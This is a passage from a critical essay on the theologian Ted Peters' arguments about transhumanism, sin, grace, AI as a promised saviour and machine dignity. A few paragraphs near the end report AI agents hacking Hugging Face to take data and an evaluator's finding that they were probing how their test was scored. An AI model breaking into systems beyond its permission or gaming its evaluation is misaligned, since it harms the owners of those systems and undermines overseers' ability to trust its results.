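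Peters cites in support the Catholic theologian Terence Nichols, who says that eternal life is a gift God gives after death and that nobody can reach it by postponing death. The philosopher Benedikt Göcke adds that the length of a life makes no difference to its standing before God, since a short life can be morally exemplary and a very long one horrendous. Göcke therefore calls transhumanist immortality theologically irrelevant, and Peters stresses that Göcke does not call it immoral. But if it is only irrelevant, a Christian may accept de Grey's treatments like any other medicine, so Peters needs his other argument to object to living for a thousand years.

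### A fault in the will

Peters (2019), in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*, makes his case without using the words futurum and adventus at all. He still speaks of God's promise, but he argues mainly from sin:

1. Sin estranges people from God and from one another.
2. Sin is a fault in the will. People who know perfectly well what is right can still decide to do wrong.
3. Greater intelligence gives people more knowledge and ability, but it does not change what they want.
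4. So greater intelligence cannot heal the estrangement, and it gives people who want to do harm more power to do it.

Peters then says that only divine grace can transform the will. This does not follow from the other four claims, because something besides intelligence or grace might transform it.

Peters thinks transhumanists make the same mistake as the Gnostics, religious groups of the early Christian centuries who taught that knowledge redeems the spirit. In his summary, the Gnostics believed that each person carries a smothered divine spark and waits in darkness for a redeemer to bring secret knowledge. He says transhumanists replace the spark with intelligence and the redeemer with the Singularity. The early Christians replied that people's trouble was sin, not ignorance, and Peters gives transhumanists the same reply.

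The comparison with Gnosticism suits Kurzweil better than de Grey. Many Gnostics wanted to escape the body, as does anyone who hopes to upload his mind, but de Grey wants to keep the body in good repair. The Gnostics also sought knowledge of where the soul came from and how it could return, which nobody expects a faster computer to supply. Still, Peters has found a real assumption in Kurzweil, who wrote that the purpose of the universe is "to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge".

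Peters considers love the highest value. He says that more intelligence could make evil more destructive, whereas more love brings more compassion and peace, however intelligent people are. In the talk he credits a similar ranking to James Ledford, a Christian transhumanist he had met at a conference, who told him that people can use intelligence for good or evil but love only for good. So a transhumanist can rank love first. The ranking needs some qualification, since loving people who don't know what they are doing can cause a great deal of suffering, and a devoted parent with a sick child still needs a competent doctor.

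Plenty of history supports Peters' third premise. He draws on the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and his teacher Langdon Gilkey, who both thought, with the two world wars in mind, that every advance in technology brings an equal advance in the power to destroy. "Equal" is hard to justify, because vaccines have surely saved more lives than their misuse has taken. But clever people plainly do terrible things, and Kurzweil's answer about computer viruses tends to support Peters. Kurzweil said that good people would have to stay smarter than the virus makers, which, as Peters points out, means that the struggle will continue and human nature will not have changed.

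### Could technology improve people's motives?

A transhumanist can accept all this and propose to work on the will directly. After the talk, an audience member suggested that malice is rooted in brain chemistry, so technology could eventually correct ethical defects too. Peters told a story about Socrates, who expected to be free of greed once he was free of his body, and asked whether Kurzweil thought uploaded minds would lose the desires that lead to wrongdoing. The questioner doubted it and said he could imagine uploaded minds being as nasty as anybody. Peters did not answer the original suggestion before the conversation moved on.

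Peters returned to the subject about eight years later in *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022), which argues that intelligence has no built-in moral compass, and that people advance spiritually only if they direct their intelligence towards loving God and their neighbour. In the reviews published with the paper, one referee asks whether anybody has ever denied this or whether the paper attacks a straw man. The referee also says it almost entirely ignores the literature on moral bioenhancement, the attempt to make people behave better by biological means. They thought Peters had picked an easy target in genetics and should consider drugs, brain stimulation and psychedelics.

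In reply, Peters said he had now set his discussion of genetics within the wider debate. The published article names the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who want society to pursue moral bioenhancement, and others who think it will not work soon, if ever. Peters grants that drugs can influence people's moral dispositions. But he does not wait for the debate to be settled, because he thinks moral and spiritual growth requires a person's willing participation. He quotes the ethicist Lisa Fullam, who says traits people are born with are not virtues, and that a person acquires a virtuous character only through self-discipline.

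This appeal to self-discipline isn't enough, because nobody chooses their temperament or upbringing, and both affect how hard self-discipline is. If a drug made a violent man less prone to rage, he would still have to decide how to treat his family, but he would more often decide well. The appeal is also odd for a Lutheran. Lutherans allow that people can train themselves in ordinary decency, but Peters is writing about holiness, and he has spent decades denying that people can cure their own wills by trying harder.

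Peters could draw a better reply from his 2019 article, where salvation includes forgiveness. Suppose engineers produced a pill that made people kind. It would not forgive them for what they had done before or reconcile them to God, because both require someone else to act. On this view, no improvement in behaviour could amount to salvation. This protects the claim that grace is necessary, but it gives atheists less reason to accept the argument. An atheist can agree with Peters that clever people are not always good, but has no reason to agree that only God can put right what remains wrong with people after the pill.

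### Technology as a means of grace

Peters does not oppose technology, however, and describes himself as a transhumanist sympathiser. He thinks adventus makes human creativity possible. In the talk he hoped that transhumanists would give their project "their best shot", because even if they failed to produce a utopia, the by-products might improve people's health. When somebody objected that engineers have to make their own heaven, Peters answered that he did not see it as a choice between God's gift and human invention. People imagine a better world, and engineers try to move the present one towards it.

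The theologian Celia Deane-Drummond wrote in 2009 that she was warier than Peters of the slide from enhancement to transhumanism. In a note to his 2022 article, Peters advises theologians to board the transhumanist train and get off when it approaches danger. But he sometimes sounds as if he rejects transhumanism from the start. The 2019 article says that belonging to the species *Homo sapiens* is "plenty good enough", since God created people this way. That is hard to reconcile with his usual view that God has not finished creating human beings.

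Peters spent most of a decade evaluating transhumanism theologically, and in 2022 he, Arvin Gouw and Brian Patrick Green published the collection *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*. It includes Buddhist and Unitarian supporters of transhumanism as well as critics such as the Jewish scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson. Peters also interviewed several contributors for his column.

One was Micah Redding, a software developer who directs the Christian Transhumanist Association, which grew up among evangelical Protestants from 2014. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2022), Redding argues that people make things because God made them in the image of a creator, so technology is part of what God redeems and part of how people serve him. He points out that Christians have always used technology, including farming to produce the bread and wine for Communion and printing to spread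 the Bible. Human beings are also the only species that could deflect an asteroid, and he thinks this is the kind of care for creation that God asks of them in Genesis.

Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, goes further in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 5* (2022), urging believers to see science and technology as means that God's grace has given them and that they have a duty to use ethically. His theology makes this easier for him than for Peters. Cannon explains that in Mormon teaching God has a body, organised the world from matter and laws as eternal as himself rather than creating it from nothing, and wants human beings to become like him. For someone who believes this, what God does differs largely in degree from what people could learn to do, so there is little to distinguish *adventus*, the future that comes from God, from a future that people make.

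Peters agrees with Redding that people are created co-creators, but warns that evolution doesn't guarantee progress and that humanity could just as easily destroy itself. He tells Cannon that technology can be a blessing or a curse, and that only grace can deliver people from this ambiguity. This doesn't quite answer Cannon, who thinks God's grace works through technology, not that technology replaces it. Lutherans similarly believe that grace works through bread and wine, which people also make and abuse. Peters could reply that God has promised to work through the sacraments but has made no such promise about gene editing. That would be a good Lutheran answer, based on what God has promised rather than on how badly people behave.

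Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, comes closer to a settlement. He dislikes the name "Christian transhumanism", because the noun carries the weight and secular people, some of them hostile to religion, have decided what it means. He prefers "Transhumanist Christianity". Under that name Christians could look over transhumanist ideas as shoppers feel avocados, and take home whatever served their own mission. He sets three conditions:

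- They must thank God for human creativity.
- They must treat technology only as a means, and let their faith determine the ends.
- They must be realistic about sin and rely on grace for salvation.

The change of name matters less than Peters suggests. In his Patheos post *Religious Transhumanism 9* (2023), he says that secular transhumanism is inescapably Pelagian and that nobody can make such a worldview Christian. But Blackford had told him long before that the movement has no agreed creed. A person can think it good to enhance human abilities without expecting to be saved by it. Redding already meets the first two conditions, and he also recognizes sin, since he fears that people will develop methods for controlling AI and then use them on one another. Peters also says in the 2023 post that the term "Christian transhumanism" is not a mistake.

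Peters will not compromise on his third condition. He argues in 2024 that a technological immortality would be "an unredeemed immortality", which would make people's estrangement from God permanent. As in 2019, he does not mention futurum or adventus, but he reports a challenge to that distinction from Ronald Cole-Turner, a Reformed theologian who supports Christian transhumanism. Cole-Turner agrees that Christians hope for more than creation can produce by itself. But he holds that God's transforming presence always comes through created things, and that theologians have drawn too sharp a contrast between God's gift and the new things that emerge from creation, including technology.

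Peters reports this with apparent approval, as strengthening the bridge between Christians and transhumanists. If he accepts it, he can still say that no amount of engineering will produce the new creation, but he can no longer rule out that God might use some engineering in the process, and certainly not on the ground that engineering belongs to futurum.

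## Artificial intelligence as a promised saviour, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Peters had turned from longevity researchers to the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). In a series of online posts called "Technological Salvation? Really?" he asks whether AI can deliver what believers expect from God. In *Resources for Public Theology*, Peters (2026) lists five parts of the series as of March 2026, including one on the apocalyptic politics of the investor Peter Thiel. An eighth part appeared later.

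### Trust in progress as idolatry

Peters (2025), in *Technological Salvation?*, takes the phrase "ideology of technological salvation" from Adam Becker, a physicist and science writer who published *More Everything Forever* that year. Becker uses it for a belief he finds among Silicon Valley's billionaires, that once engineers have aligned AI, or got it to pursue what people want, technology will take care of everything else, including the limits on economic growth and the human lifespan. He thinks they are wrong because the worst dangers, including global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war, are "social problems, requiring social solutions" and do not come from a lack of technology.

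Peters remarks that Becker has no doctrine of sin and no hope for grace, yet sees what anyone can see if they look, that the human race cripples itself. This reads rather too much into Becker, because he calls the problem political. People who call a problem political usually think politics could solve it, and a Lutheran does not think politics can cure the will. Becker better supports what Blackford told Peters years before, that a person can distrust the promises of technology without any theology.

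Becker's argument is also incomplete, because technology can change how hard a political problem is to solve. Governments find it easier to agree to burn less coal when solar power is cheap. Peters makes the more careful claim that no technical fix for the climate will work without a moral commitment. That may well be true even if technology contributes most of the solution.

Peters takes the doctrine that Becker lacks from his teacher Gilkey, who wrote in 1976 that the real threat was "human concupiscence", or disordered desire, rather than technology by itself or the limits of nature. In Gilkey's view, a technological and commercial culture intensifies this desire and provides the means to act on it.

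Peters then adds the charge of idolatry, the worship of something finite in place of God. He quotes John Calvin, who called human nature "a perpetual factory of idols", and Pope Francis, who warned in 2025 against putting a human artefact in God's place. Nathan Mladin of Theos, a British think tank, comes closest to Peters' older argument, expressing the ideas of adventus and prolepsis without using the terms. Mladin says transhumanists treat the body as a project to complete, whereas Christians look forward to receiving an imperishable body as a gift, with the risen Jesus as its preview.

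Calling a hope idolatrous does not show that it is false. A patient who expects a new drug to cure her cancer is not worshipping the drug. She would be an idolater only if she looked to it for something only God can give, and nobody can say what that is without first accepting some theology. Peters, however, concludes fairly modestly that the warnings against technological salvation are sound advice and that people should keep AI aligned with values that help humans flourish.

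### Thesis, antithesis, synthesis

In early 2026, in the fourth part of the series, Peters' *Technological Salvation?* sorts the participants with a scheme borrowed from the philosopher Hegel:

- **Thesis:** powerful AI will bring utopia, and transhumanism will bring immortality.
- **Antithesis:** technology can do neither, and people who trust it to do so have made an idol and should return to God's promises of grace.
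- **Synthesis:** human creativity is a gift from God, so people, as created co-creators, should use AI as a tool for God's purposes.

Peters's main example of the thesis is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined that within five to ten years powerful AI might help defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and revive liberal democracy. Peters likens this future to "a utopian city on a hill". In January 2026 Amodei published a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about what could go wrong. Peters finds the prospects it describes close to terrifying, though he notes Amodei's assurance that people can manage the risks. Peters reads the first essay as the thesis and the warnings in the second as part of the antithesis.

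But Amodei warns about danger, not about idolatry, which is the subject of the antithesis. Someone can be terrified of a technology and still expect it to bring utopia if people handle it properly. As Peters describes him, Amodei seems to think something like this, so his second essay qualifies the thesis without adopting the antithesis.

It is also doubtful that the first essay, as Peters quotes it, promises salvation, since it includes cures and prosperity but no resurrection or forgiveness. Peters brings in immortality by adding the transhumanists' hopes to Amodei's. He has urged Christians since the 1970s to work against hunger and poverty, so he can hardly object to Amodei's aims, though he can object to the confidence that technology will achieve them.

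The scheme also fits religious transhumanists poorly. Peters puts the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon under the thesis, but Cannon's view of technology as a means of God's grace sounds much more like the synthesis.

Peters ends the fourth part after the thesis and leaves the antithesis and the synthesis to the fifth, but he fairly clearly favours the synthesis. It uses his vocabulary of created co-creators, and in 2024 he had already told Christians to treat technology as a means and let faith determine the ends. He keeps the antithesis's denial that technology can save anyone. The synthesis accepts the machines but rejects all of the religious hope placed in them, so it is not really halfway between the other two positions. Many people who hold the antithesis would accept the synthesis. Pope Francis, for instance, warned against idolatry but also encouraged science and technology as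 part of humanity's collaboration with God.

### Should society make a posthuman species?

Later in 2026 Peters asked several scholars to debate whether society should support advancing AI to enhance humanity and even create a posthuman species. He began with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, the encyclical is Leo's first major document and deals with the "distorting effects of technological power".

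The eighth episode is Peters' *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, which quotes Leo's warning against an outlook that "promises a purely technical form of salvation". Peters also compares a recent OpenAI model to a tiger that has escaped from the zoo, and says it hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal its data. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

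Tirosh-Samuelson, who had edited the 2008 issue in which Peters criticised transhumanism, argues against the proposition and calls the hope that technology will save humanity "false messianism". She describes transhumanism as a programme for the "planned obsolescence" of humanity, in which people will first enhance themselves and then merge with machines, and the resulting hybrids will make biological humans obsolete. She regards AI as this ideology's main accomplishment. She grants that it has helped in medicine, but blames it for a new class of tech oligarchs, lost jobs, loneliness, damage to education and heavy use of water and minerals. She wants governments to regulate AI, hold its makers accountable and tax technology companies to compensate the people they have harmed.

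Gouw, a geneticist and theologian who edited the 2022 anthology with Peters, replies that Tirosh-Samuelson treats several different things as one. A doctor who uses AI to diagnose cancer is not replacing humanity, he argues, and neither is an engineer whose implant lets a paralysed person move. He also thinks she has accepted the determinism she dislikes in transhumanists, because she presents destruction as almost as inevitable as they believe progress to be. He points out that exploitation and inequality are much older than AI, and recommends asking who owns AI, who benefits and who bears the risks.

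These are good replies to her history, though she could accept most of them and still oppose a posthuman species. Gouw's theological reply matters more for Peters. He says Tirosh-Samuelson treats human nature as static and makes the preservation of present biology a moral goal in itself. Gouw prefers to begin, as the Swiss theologian Karl Barth did, with what God has revealed in Jesus Christ. One can set out his argument like this:

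1. Christ shows what human beings will finally be, and this, not their present biology, defines human nature.
2. So people do not violate human nature merely by changing their biology.
3. God will transform human beings by grace, and God can work through human history.
4. So the transformation might include technology.

Peters accepts the first premise. In *Religious Transhumanism 10*, Peters (2023) says that Christ exemplifies ideal human nature, and he has long held that nobody's nature is complete until God completes it. The second step follows and removes one common objection to enhancement. Peters can also accept the third. In a post on Patheos, he wrote that God's future nullifies what has been evil in history, selects what has been wholesome and transforms the whole creation. If God selects what has been wholesome, that could include medical inventions.

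Gouw's conclusion is weak, however, and he hedges it with "might". His premises allow that technology could play a part in the transformation but do not show that it does. They also do not help distinguish enhancements that bring people closer to Christ from those that take them further away. A sharper memory or a longer life would not obviously do either. Gouw partly recognises this, since he cites Barth's warning against identifying the course of history with God's purposes. He also says his comments are not really a rebuttal, and he agrees with Tirosh-Samuelson that enhancement can become Pelagian and that technological progress is not moral progress.

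Still, Gouw shows that someone can start from a doctrine of the future much like Peters' and end up more open to the posthuman. Peters therefore needs another reason to be more cautious, and the one he gives in 2023 is sin. He expects enhanced people to have more capacity for "avarice, violence, and destruction" and to be no nearer to Christ.

### Agreement about salvation

The two scholars who argue for the proposition in later episodes also deny that technology saves. Carolina Sanz de la Fuente, an ethicist trained in Mexico, supports the proposition in Peters' *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, but warns that nobody should expect salvation from AI, because humanity's basic problems come from a lack of empathy, love and relationship. Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion, gives it qualified support in Peters' *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*. He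 thinks Paul's "spiritual body" makes even radical enhancement conceivable for Christians, and that posthumans might be persons God has created. He compares them to intelligent aliens, whom theologians can imagine without thinking less of God or of human beings.

Peters answers Mercer in a few lines. He says that speculation about posthuman superintelligence is realistic, and he agrees with Mercer that technological progress "cannot save us from our sinful condition". He then asks, "Need I say more?" His answer is probably incomplete, because Mercer had voted for the proposition and Peters agrees only with his reservations. People on both sides accept that technology cannot save anyone, so that claim cannot settle whether to build a posthuman species.

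Peters gives his clearest verdict in his reply to Sanz de la Fuente. She thinks Leo defends human dignity by setting human beings above everything else, and that this way of thinking helped cause the environmental crisis. She suggests giving AI a different, lesser kind of dignity so that programmers and users will stop and reflect. She draws on Bostrom, who describes one kind of dignity as a quality that some things have and others lack. Peters worries that if dignity is a quality, enhanced people could have more of it than others. He does not want to give up the equal dignity of each person "even if the metaphysics on which it is constructed is being superseded", and he compares doing so to placing a sports bet on transhumanism.

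The worry is reasonable, and Peters had the same worry about Cobb and Birch decades earlier. But he now defends inherited dignity as a safeguard while admitting that its foundation may be unsound. His older theology gave him a better defence, since dignity that rests on God's promise is no greater for an enhanced person than for anyone else.

### Dignity for a machine

In July 2025 Peters had asked what would happen if machines themselves deserved dignity. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, Peters (2025) makes selfhood the test. A machine would need "self-generated intentionality manifest as agency", which roughly means that it would have to form its own goals and act on them. Peters also includes this in his definition of intelligence, alongside traits such as communication, problem-solving and judgement, so he concludes that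 machines can calculate but are not yet intelligent. If a machine did become a self, people might be obliged to confer dignity on it, especially if it claimed that dignity.

He sees a dilemma. If governments restrict AI to being a tool, a machine self may never emerge, and nobody will learn whether one was possible. If people let one emerge and then force it to serve them, they will be slavers. Enslaving somebody is much worse than leaving a question unanswered, so the dilemma favours strict limits, which Peters later supports. In Peters' *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Ahmed Khater*, Khater, a scholar of Islam, argues that Islamic law already has rules for harm done through animals, agents and hired workers, and that responsibility for AI should likewise stay with the people who design, own or operate it. Peters "enthusiastically" agrees that religious and governmental authorities should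 set guardrails.

Peters's test of selfhood fits badly with his earlier account of dignity. He wanted people to confer dignity on the poor labourer for what she will become, but he requires a machine to show selfhood first. He could say that God has promised a future to human beings but not to computers. Selfhood would then not be enough to give a machine dignity, though in 2025 he thinks it might be.

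He is also unsure what a self is. At one point in the article he describes it as a centred consciousness that views the world from its own perspective, and later as an agent, "whether conscious or unconscious", that sets and pursues goals. The difference matters when he discusses Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In Peters' *Debating AI. Noreen Herzfeld asks*, the computer scientist and theologian Noreen Herzfeld discusses a July 2026 paper by Anthropic, whose researchers found an internal workspace in which Claude holds concepts that may never appear in its answer. Herzfeld accepts that this resembles access consciousness, the kind that makes information available for reasoning, but she sees no sign of phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to have an experience. She says Claude can connect "swing" with "happy" but has never felt a swing lift it into the air.

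Peters is relieved, and concludes that Claude remains a tool and that "the dignity crisis is not yet upon us". Herzfeld's argument supports this conclusion if a self must have experiences, but supports it much less if an unconscious agent with its own goals can be a self.

### Does the argument need unintelligent machines?

In 2019 Peters doubted that machines were intelligent, and in 2025 he still wrote that language models, the systems behind chatbots, only complete sentences. That description has become harder to defend as the models have improved. In March 2025 the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and later models handle much longer ones. In the Hugging Face break-in that Peters describes, AI agents got into another company's computers with no human directing the attack.

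Peters can still deny that such systems are intelligent, because his definition of intelligence includes selfhood. But people can infer very little from that denial about what the systems can do. A machine that is not intelligent in his sense could still cure diseases or take over most human work.

Peters's case against techno-salvation does not depend on the denial, because it rests on the state of the human will. In 2023 he applied it to enhanced intelligence in a body or outside one, so he was assuming for the sake of argument that the enhancement would work. More capable machines make his warning about misuse more urgent, but they are not evidence that anyone's will has improved.

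Peters says that intelligence cannot heal a sinful will, but a machine without a self has no sinful will to heal. This poses some difficulty for his argument, because someone might hope that such a machine would govern people better than they govern themselves. Peters could answer that sinners would build the machine and decide its purpose. If the machine became a self, it might choose evil too, but he would need a further argument to show that a mind with no human ancestors must share in human sin.

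If people did manage to build a wise and harmless machine, though, it might restrain wrongdoing without making anybody righteous before God, as Lutherans have traditionally thought good government can do. Peters would be right to deny that this was salvation, but he would have no reason to refuse the help.
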